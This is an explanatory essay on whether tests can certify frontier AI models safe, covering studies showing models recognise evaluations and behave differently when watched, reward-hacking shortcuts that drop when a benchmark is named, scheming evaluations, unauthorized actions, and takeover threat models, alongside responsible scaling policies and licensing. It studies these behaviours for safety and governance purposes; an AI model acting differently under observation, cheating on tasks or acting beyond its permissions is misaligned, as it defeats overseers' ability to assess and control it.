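In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine frontier models to classify 1,000 transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 sources. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. According to Li and colleagues, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model had acted as an agent.

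Li and colleagues at the research programme LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute repeated the exercise with newer models. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed intended to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The team chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that works well for one can leave another scarcely more accurate than guessing.

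The twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. These models are now several releases old, and if the trend has continued, today's models are better at recognising tests.

These scores depend partly on which model wrote the transcript, which accounted for about 11% of the variation. Every model tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. Li and colleagues also asked their question directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the possibility in the middle of a task. They therefore treat their results as an upper limit on recognition, provided the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

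Li and colleagues cite two counts from 2025 of how often models bring up being tested unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of harmful aims. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These counts miss any recognition a model doesn't put into words. Anthropic has since written that the absence of such remarks is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition.

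Recognising a test would be harmless if models behaved the same way whether or not they recognised it, and some evidence suggests that many do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises two studies from this year. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they write that they are in a test. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities that vary independently. A high recognition score therefore does not by itself show that a model's test results are misleading.

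A small experiment from November 2026 is less reassuring. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Some prompts began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if it is right, sensitivity to testing went from slight to large between one release and the next, and anyone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would have underestimated its cheating on this task by a factor of about five.

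*A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was probably the right response, but a licensing authority that did the same for every such model would soon be able to approve very few.

### Can developers check aims from the inside?

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a network. If they could find a model's aims there, regulators could rely much less on its behaviour. As a network processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. One common tool for studying them is a probe, a simple classifier. To build one, researchers collect activations from two sets of labelled examples, such as tests and real use, and look for the pattern that best separates them.

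Probes can detect when a model recognises that it is being tested. Li and colleagues recount that in 2025 Nguyen's team found this recognition in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and that Chaudhary and colleagues found the signal grew predictably with model size across four families of open models. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations during a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, the model then behaved as it did with real users.

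This is the most direct answer yet to the certification argument, because a test becomes informative again if developers can stop a model from recognising it. But Hua's team had put the behaviour into the model themselves, so they knew what it did outside tests and could check that the adjustment had worked. A developer who wants to know how a model would act with a real chance of taking power has no known behaviour to compare the test result with.

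Anthropic now uses interpretability in its assessments of new models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readouts connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic published these figures, but cheema objects that it gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A regulator would therefore have reason to distrust the audit but no way to correct for the effect of that awareness.

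Detecting a model's aims is harder than detecting whether it recognizes a test, mainly because a probe needs labelled examples. Researchers have thousands of transcripts known to come from tests, but they lack a similar set of frontier models confirmed to have acquired hidden harmful aims by accident. They therefore train misaligned models on purpose and hope that these resemble ones that arise unintentionally.

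If a probe flagged 99% of harmful models and cleared almost every safe one, a single clear result would supply the full 100 to 1 likelihood ratio from the calculations above. To be 95% confident that the probe missed fewer than 1% of harmful models, developers would have to try it on about 300 models with hidden harmful aims and catch every one. Those 300 would also have to resemble the model under review, and nobody can confirm the resemblance without already knowing that model's aims.

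### Attempts to write the safety case

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that companies were unlikely to produce "high-assurance" safety cases in time. He meant arguments, open to outside audit, showing that the existential risk from a company over its lifetime is below about 0.25%. He based the number partly on ordinary death rates (in rich countries, around 0.2% of people under 50 die each year) and said he had some sympathy for a limit of 1%. He gave a company less than a 20% chance of making such a case if, within four years, it built AI that outperformed top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

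One obstacle is theft. The case would have to show that the most capable states could not steal the model, and Greenblatt doubted that any company could achieve this in four years without crippling its own work.

The other is scheming. He thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence from a model's architecture, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models would all turn out well. Even then, he might put the chance of scheming at around 3%, and the company would need further evidence favouring safety by about 13 to 1. He considered it very unlikely that researchers would fully reverse-engineer a frontier model in that time. Optimistically, help from AI systems might add six years' worth of research, but five of those years would come from systems powerful enough to need safety cases themselves.

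Greenblatt also distinguishes between a model being safe and a company being able to show that it is. A model might have an 80% chance of being safe, but the company might have no way to tell whether it is. A regulator that refused every such model would turn away four safe ones for each dangerous one. People will disagree about whether stopping the dangerous model justifies blocking the four safe ones.

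He reached a different conclusion from MIRI. He thought companies would carry on without high-assurance cases, and that a more responsible company probably shouldn't stop alone, because it could use its models to reduce the danger from less careful rivals.

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk its own models pose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the independent evaluator METR reviewed, judged that the company's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of actions that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its argument into eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all of its behaviour without its developers knowing. Anthropic gives four grounds for this claim: experience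 with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. It rates two of the four as showing only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its September system card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The change is encouraging in one respect, because it shows that the assessment can get worse. But a regulator would struggle to turn either phrase into a number and compare it with 0.25%. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for the next release in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and wrote that such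 risk assessments "continue to ultimately be a function of vibes". He still thought most of the resulting decisions were good, and he tentatively agreed with the "low" rating.

The AI Futures Project is more doubtful than Greenblatt that anyone could write a convincing case at present. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a system in which, before deploying a model, a company must persuade outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if they are unconvinced. Westover writes that for a model capable enough to be dangerous, nobody knows how to make a compelling case "even in theory". Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would probably go on much as before, but with the auditors' approval. Westover concedes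 that the system might also hold safe models back for too long.

Even a perfect test would not satisfy Westover. Suppose a test could show with certainty whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. If a company withheld a model that failed, thieves might still steal it or the methods for building it. The warning might also come too late to negotiate an international agreement.

Westover recommends slowing AI research immediately, with limits that require no verdict on any particular model, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. So the certification argument counts against licences and test-based pauses far more than against such limits. Lifland, Westover's colleague at the project, accepts in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given current knowledge, but still wants governments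 to be able to block models, since the alternative is to trust the companies.

### Is the standard too strict?

Greenblatt's 0.25% limit already allows some risk, but it may seem unreasonably strict when regulators approve airliners that could crash. A higher limit would require much weaker evidence. Starting from a 20% risk, a regulator that would accept 5% needs evidence that favors safety by only about 5 to 1. Greenblatt agrees that safety cases are more achievable under a higher limit, although theft would remain a problem. Whether to accept a 5% chance of existential catastrophe is a moral and political question, and most people would probably say no.

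The comparison with aircraft also partly supports the pessimists. Aviation regulators commonly want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Engineers instead work from how often each part fails and show that several would have to fail together to bring the aircraft down. Developers cannot yet do this for a neural network because they don't know what its parts do.

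A better reply is that weak tests can add up. Four independent lines of evidence that each favour safety by 3 to 1 together favour it by 81 to 1, which is most of the way to the target. Anthropic takes roughly this approach in its reports, which is sensible.

Combining lines of evidence works only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model with harmful aims would get past all of them, perhaps because the developers have misunderstood something basic about how such models behave. However many lines they add, the combined evidence can never favour safety by more than 20 to 1, and a 20% suspicion that the model has harmful aims can never fall below about 1.2%. To reach 100 to 1, the chance of a shared failure has to be under 1%. Anthropic's four grounds overlap to some extent, because the company judged its earlier models with many of the same methods that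 it applies to the new ones. A check on a model's internals would help more than another behavioural test, because it is more likely to fail for a different reason.

A model that can't be certified as safe now may be certifiable later, and the UK AI Security Institute has a team trying to make that possible. Pfau (2025) explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that the team divides broad safety claims into smaller problems, which different researchers can work on in parallel with mathematical proofs and experiments. The experts consulted for *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* thought that some safety cases for catastrophic risks were possible but that comprehensive ones were unlikely for at least four years. They saw the largest gaps in methodology, basic science and technical safety. Their forecast is discouraging for a company that expects to build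 superintelligence sooner, but it doesn't rule out certification later.

### Which version of the argument holds up?

A future test might certify a model that is opaque today. Models are opaque because today's tools are limited, and a validated probe, or a theory of how training produces aims, would make them less opaque. The experiment by Hua and colleagues suggests that such progress is possible, at least on models whose behaviour researchers already understand.

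There is a good case that behavioural tests alone cannot certify a model as safe if it could recognise the tests and would be dangerous if its aims were bad. Current interpretability methods do not fill the gap, because nobody has shown how often they would miss a harmful aim. On the public evidence, no combination of methods available in December 2026 comes close to providing evidence that favours safety by 100 to 1 for a model capable of taking power. People who start with a low suspicion, or who will accept a risk of several per cent, can reasonably say that they don't need evidence that strong. But for anyone who initially puts the risk at 20% or more and wants it well below 1%, no test result available today could justify ending a pause on such a model.

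This rules out a licence or a restart based on current tests, but it sets no minimum length for the wait, because a good probe might arrive in three years or in fifty.

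## Why do pessimists distrust pauses triggered by capability thresholds?

Tests are better at showing what a model can do than whether its aims are good, so a conditional pause takes effect when a dangerous ability appears. Since 2023, companies have tried this approach through responsible scaling policies (RSPs), which state in advance which abilities would make a developer add safeguards or stop. Pessimists doubt that a company would stop in time, or at all. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from Anthropic, which published the first RSP and has revised it many times.

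### From a dangerous ability to a pause

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave the standard definition. An RSP specifies what level of model capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when the developer would have to stop releasing or training more capable models until those protections improved.

Suppose the danger is an AI agent that copies itself onto other computers and keeps running without human help. The developer turns each step this would require, such as renting a server or getting round a security check, into a test task, then picks a score that will count as a warning. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the example in 2023 of pausing when a model can do 80% of the subtasks with 80% reliability.

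The developer tests its models at intervals, after extra training on tasks similar to those in the tests to bring out their full ability. If a model scores above the threshold, the developer has to pause only if the safeguards it promised for that level aren't ready. A company that prepares well could therefore cross every threshold without ever stopping. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, described this outcome as the goal in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023).

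Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, grouped its requirements into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). At ASL-3, the company aimed to make its models' weights so hard to steal that criminals would probably fail and even a state would have to spend heavily to succeed. It also promised to define ASL-4 and its tests, with the board's approval, before training anything beyond ASL-3.

### Why a condition seemed easier to agree on than a ban

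Besides Shah and Christiano, two other researchers argued for conditional pauses that autumn: Evan Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, and Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*. Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. Before that, he was a research fellow at MIRI for three years. Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and declared a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

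None of the people who proposed these conditional pauses thought the danger was small. Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built very powerful AI soon on the current path. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, the world would immediately pause AI development, including new AI hardware. But he saw little chance of agreement on that, because some people thought the risks far-fetched, some expected research to deal with them in time, and some cared more about staying ahead of rival countries. He thought all of them could accept that certain abilities would justify stopping, and a sceptic who expects no model to reach the threshold gives up nothing by agreeing to it.

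Shah similarly argued that a conditional pause doesn't require anyone to stop something they already do. He thought a later pause would be more useful because researchers would have more capable models to study, and that it would probably last longer because the evidence of danger would be clearer. He wrote that a complete ban on progress, combined with a closely monitored government project to build safe AI, might be the best outcome, but he set it aside as unrealistic.

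Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what should end it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into a responsible scaling policy (RSP). In his view, people with no such condition want a stop rather than a pause. He sympathised with them but thought laboratories and governments would not accept a stop yet, because it would require sacrifices now rather than in a hypothetical future. He thought the best route even for these people was an RSP with thresholds that were "essentially impossible to meet".

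His plan ended in something close to a halt. Companies would first promise to stop at certain capabilities, and governments would turn the promises into law. Once models were capable enough to attempt a takeover, a developer could continue only if it understood its model's internals well enough to rule out hidden aims. He admitted that nobody knew how to test for this, and he wanted policies to leave an explicit gap for a test that researchers would supply later. Companies could not scale further until then. MIRI would have little reason to object to that final rule, but its members doubt that any company would still be following the policy when the rule applied.

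Christiano guessed that a very good RSP, properly implemented, could cut the risk by perhaps a factor of ten. He accepted that people could fairly complain about a "responsible" company that caused a 1% risk of extinction. MIRI's estimate is above 90%, so a tenfold cut would still leave it at about 9%. Christiano, Karnofsky and METR all wrote in 2023 that voluntary policies would not be enough without regulation. (Other critics accused supporters of RSPs of playing down a private belief that all such work should stop.)

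### How capable is too capable?

Shah's example shows how hard it is to choose a threshold. Suppose an agent has to complete ten steps in a row to escape, and it succeeds at each step 80% of the time. It would escape in only about 11% of attempts, but if it could try twenty times without anyone noticing, it would have about a 90% chance of escaping at least once. How safe an 80% threshold is therefore depends on how many attempts the agent gets, which a capability test doesn't measure.

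Anthropic's first policy did not fully specify a criterion for more capable models. A participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called it "an RSP IOU on the most important questions". Another critic, commenting under Hubinger's post, worried that without robust measures, people under pressure for results would eventually fill the gap by pretending to know more than they did, and that a concrete number would make the pretence look respectable.

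In early 2025, a commenter looking back at Hubinger's post noted that Anthropic still had not added the requirements it had promised for ASL-4, about a year and a half after its policy came out. Hubinger replied to a similar complaint in a later forum comment, saying that the ASL-4 thresholds were by then clearly specified and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 before release and found that it did not reach them. His reply answers the charge that Anthropic never defined the danger level, but it doesn't show that the level was the right one. Pessimists can't offer a better one, because they think nobody can locate the point of no return.

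### What happened to the promise to pause

A developer usually sets a capability threshold when no model is near it. By the time a model approaches, the developer has spent heavily on that model, and rivals may be close behind. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a promise that suits someone today may not suit them when they have to keep it. Hubinger counted it as an advantage of conditional pauses that companies would more readily agree to give up future value than present value. The same tendency makes them likely to want to revise the promise later.

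Anthropic's policy has changed in roughly this way.

| Date | The commitment to pause |
|---|---|
| September 2023 (version 1.0) | Anthropic must temporarily pause training if scaling outruns its ability to follow its safety procedures |
| October 2024 to May 2025 (versions 2.0 to 2.2) | The pause remains, with revised thresholds and safeguards |
| February 2026 (version 3.0) | Anthropic drops the pledge and relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review; it sets out recommendations for the whole industry separately |
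| July 2026 | The separation remains, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the stricter industry recommendations alone |

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy, which said the AI Safety Level (ASL) system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a promise to pause both development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would no longer keep that promise. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

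Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than tying the company to the mast. But in the myth, Odysseus asks his crew to tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to change course once he hears the Sirens, so that kind of flexibility would defeat the purpose.

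The company's reasoning has some merit, since the world may be no safer if one careful laboratory stops while the others carry on. Greenblatt reached much the same conclusion in his work on safety cases. But rivals were racing in 2023 too, and a promise that lapses when competition is strong won't hold when it matters most.

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026, and again in July. Its August risk report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes. Some of these revisions may well be improvements, because early thresholds were crude and Christiano hoped they would get better. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of several versions, which let outsiders see what it has changed, but outsiders can't veto a change. Christiano pointed out in 2023 that the company could revise the policy just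 by publishing the revision and getting its own board's approval, and he wanted effective independent oversight.

### What if ability jumps between two tests?

A trigger has to sit far enough below the danger point to leave time to react. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every d months, the developer tests every t months, and it goes on training for s months while it builds the safeguards. In the worst case, the model crosses the threshold just after a test. For the safeguards to be ready in time, the trigger has to be lower than the danger point by a factor of

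2^((t + s) / d)

The table uses invented numbers, with a test every three months.

| Ability doubles every | Factor if training stops as soon as the test detects the ability | Factor if training continues for nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 | 8 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 64 |

A developer that keeps training after reaching a capability threshold needs a much larger safety margin than one that stops, and that margin grows quickly if progress speeds up. If a trigger at one eighth of the danger level gives twelve months' warning, it gives only six when progress is twice as fast, so a fixed threshold can become unsafe. These figures also assume steady growth and a known danger point, and pessimists dispute both assumptions.

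Christiano thought there was a well over 90% chance that the ASL-3 threshold in Anthropic's first policy was low enough to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. Hubinger thought it hardly mattered which dangerous ability a developer measured, because most such abilities should improve together.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview partly tested these expectations in April 2026. Because of a leap in the model's hacking ability, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Mythos found more than 10,000 previously unknown flaws across major operating systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about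 seven months ahead of the trend, though the practical gain in finding them was less clear. In the example above, with ability doubling every four months, a single release that far ahead of the trend would use up seven of the twelve months' warning.

The restriction cost Anthropic sales and lasted about two months. On 9 June the company launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had found a dangerous ability, held the model back, built protections and then continued, which is what supporters of conditional pauses had hoped for.

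But Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause before any of this happened, and the two ASL-4 thresholds that Hubinger named earlier cover weapons of mass destruction and AI research, not hacking. So the company seems to have made a new judgement rather than acted on a trigger set in advance. It also restricted a model it had already trained. Such a restriction is enough when the danger is customers misusing the model, but it doesn't help if the model might be stolen, or might act against its developer during training or internal use.

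### When AI began to speed up AI research

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, could leave very little time between one threshold and the next. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost. The second is to observe or expect two years' worth of progress in one year, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the speed-up and progress looks likely to keep accelerating.

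Anthropic makes this judgement itself, but METR has checked its work several times. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing.

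In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

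METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's data in much more depth. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

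Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on Anthropic's own capability index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

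A threshold of two falls well inside that interval, so even someone with unusually good access to the data could not tell whether Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic's policy lets the company decide what to do when a measurement is this uncertain. A stricter rule could require Anthropic to act once it can no longer rule out having crossed the threshold.

Outsiders are in a worse position than METR because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic's concern is sensible, but the redactions mean that the public has to take the most important safety judgements largely on trust. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right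 now* (2026), she concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic did after meeting the threshold

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe the threshold in its filings. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The company has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to check that judgement.

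The admission of 2 November supports the worry that triggers fire too late. Researchers can measure faster progress only after they have built the faster models, so a threshold based on observed results will always lag behind the work. Anthropic partly corrected for this by allowing expectations to count, and it used that provision to declare a threshold met when the data were ambiguous, whereas a company determined to use the uncertainty as an excuse could have waited.

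Meeting the threshold did not stop any training. Anthropic wrote that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Its policy for this stage includes recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. In October, the company had promised a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It therefore met its threshold for dangerously fast progress about two months before that framework was due.

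On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause on release protects the public from misuse, but it does little to stop AI research from accelerating, because that research depends on models the company uses internally. Amodei also announced a shorter wait of 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable.

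Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this promise with near despair. He compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks the offer amounts to slowing to 85. If AI needs six more generations to become overwhelmingly powerful, six 14-day waits add up to twelve weeks. Amodei called the wait a first small step and an experiment, so it is unfair to judge it as a complete policy. But it is the only part of the November response that directly delays the acceleration.

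Anthropic also has a strong reason not to do more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the October filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, and a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. If he is right, the business plan depends on AI building better AI, which is what the threshold is meant to flag as dangerous.

Christiano no longer thinks the world should wait for a clearer trigger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Christiano had already written in 2023 that if protective measures did not improve, the question was when to pause, not whether to.

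### Could binding law repair the triggers?

Defenders of threshold policies can point to several occasions when Anthropic held back. In May 2025 it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public for months when a release would have been commercially valuable. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported that the company also paused some training after it had dropped its formal pledge. A laboratory without thresholds or the habit of testing for them would probably have done less.

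These pauses were all partial, and Anthropic decided when each one began and what would end it. A pessimist can accept that they reduced the risk and still doubt that the company would stop for years if its safeguards turned out to be impossible to build. Anthropic has not yet faced that situation, because it has so far found a way to continue each time.

Regulation was supposed to address this weakness. Hubinger expected governments to turn voluntary policies into law, and to some extent they have. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But SB-53 lets large developers write the safety frameworks it requires them to publish and follow. The early-2025 comment on Hubinger's post concluded that the claim "voluntary RSPs are pauses done right" was wrong, but that the same claim about RSPs backed by international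 regulation might be roughly right.

A law could stop companies from rewriting the thresholds as their models approach them. It could let someone who doesn't profit from continuing decide whether to pause, and give that person the evidence that Anthropic redacted. It would also weaken the excuse that rivals are racing ahead, at least among the companies it covered. These changes would answer most of the complaint that companies judge themselves and much of the complaint that they move the thresholds.

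Legislators would still have to guess where the danger point is, because nobody can locate it, and set the trigger far enough below it to allow for jumps in capability like the one with Mythos. They could set it so low that today's frontier models already exceed it. Shah thought a cautious enough trigger could make the risk of pausing too late tiny. But the lower the trigger, the sooner sceptics have to give something up, and the harder it is to get the broad agreement that made a conditional pause attractive.

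## Would licences or a slower pace buy enough safety?

A law with a capability trigger requires legislators to guess in advance where the danger begins. Under licensing, a regulator would make that judgement for each project before it went ahead. A speed limit would require no such judgement, because it would slow every developer whether or not its models seemed dangerous. Licensing and speed limits both gained powerful supporters in 2026, including the head of Anthropic. Pessimists doubt that a regulator could tell which projects to approve, and they think the speed limits now proposed would give researchers only months more to solve a problem that needs decades.

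### How approval would work

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that governments regulate frontier models much as they regulate aircraft. Developers would have to submit their models to technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that fell short of high safety standards. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require regular public risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each developer. Axios expected the plan to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

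A regulator would still have to decide how much risk to allow. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests setting a numerical limit. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as employees at each frontier company. Each assessor would estimate the chance that the company's work over some coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average the estimates and require every company to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. Assessors would have to estimate the risk in advance because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

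Such a licence would reward precautions that a speed limit would not. A company could lower its estimated risk by choosing a safer but ten times less efficient algorithm. If the company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, it would have a strong reason to withdraw the model. The project considered this the ideal regime if someone could run it well, but also the hardest to run.

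The 1% limit comes from a worked example with guessed inputs. The project assumed that full-speed development would carry a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that American regulation could cut this to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about seventeen months. The table shows how much risk other limits would permit if three companies used their full allowance for eighteen months.

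| Limit for each company | Total risk over 18 months |
|---|---|
| 1% a month | 42% |
| 0.1% a month | 5% |
| 0.01% a month | 0.5% |
| One in a billion per hour | 0.004% |

The last row shows the American aviation authority's limit on the risk of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour. The AI Futures Project concedes that its 1% figure is "enormously high" by that standard, but still doubts that companies could easily meet it, because a training run might produce a far more capable model than anyone expected.

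### What nuclear regulators know

A regulator's numerical limit means little unless engineers can check a design against it, as they can in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. As with aircraft, engineers estimate a design's risk from the failure rates of its parts. If a cooling pump fails once in 100 years and its backup fails one time in 100 when needed, both fail together about once in 10,000 years, provided the failures are unrelated.

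Safeguards can fail together. In 2011 a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators at Fukushima at once, and three reactors melted down. Including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, five power reactors have had meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, which is worse than the American benchmark. But these accidents left people alive to learn from them, so regulators could see the gap and tighten their rules.

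An AI regulator has no failure rates for the parts of a neural network and no record of survivable takeovers. Westover is pointing to this missing knowledge in complaining that nobody knows how to make a safety case for a dangerous model, even in theory. Westover adds that legislators can't easily write down what a good safety case should contain if assessors have no agreed principles to apply.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a regulator must still set a limit on the risk that a model has hidden harmful aims. Every new model starts with a 20% chance of having them, and passing the available tests cuts the odds to a third. Developers keep working on a model until it passes, so every applicant has a remaining risk of about 8%. A regulator with a 10% limit approves them all, and one with a 5% limit refuses them all. No limit separates the safe models from the dangerous ones, because they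 have all passed the same tests.

Under the strict limit, licensing would effectively halt development until somebody found better evidence, which is close to what MIRI wants. Licensing can also have a similar effect unintentionally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new power reactor between 1978 and 2012, although high building costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of the gap. The loose limit would let development continue and add only paperwork.

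Westover expects the loose version. The AI Futures Project had already worried in August about pressure on assessors and about abuse. A government could use a judgement that nobody can check to punish a company it disliked, which is harder with a rule that applies equally to everyone.

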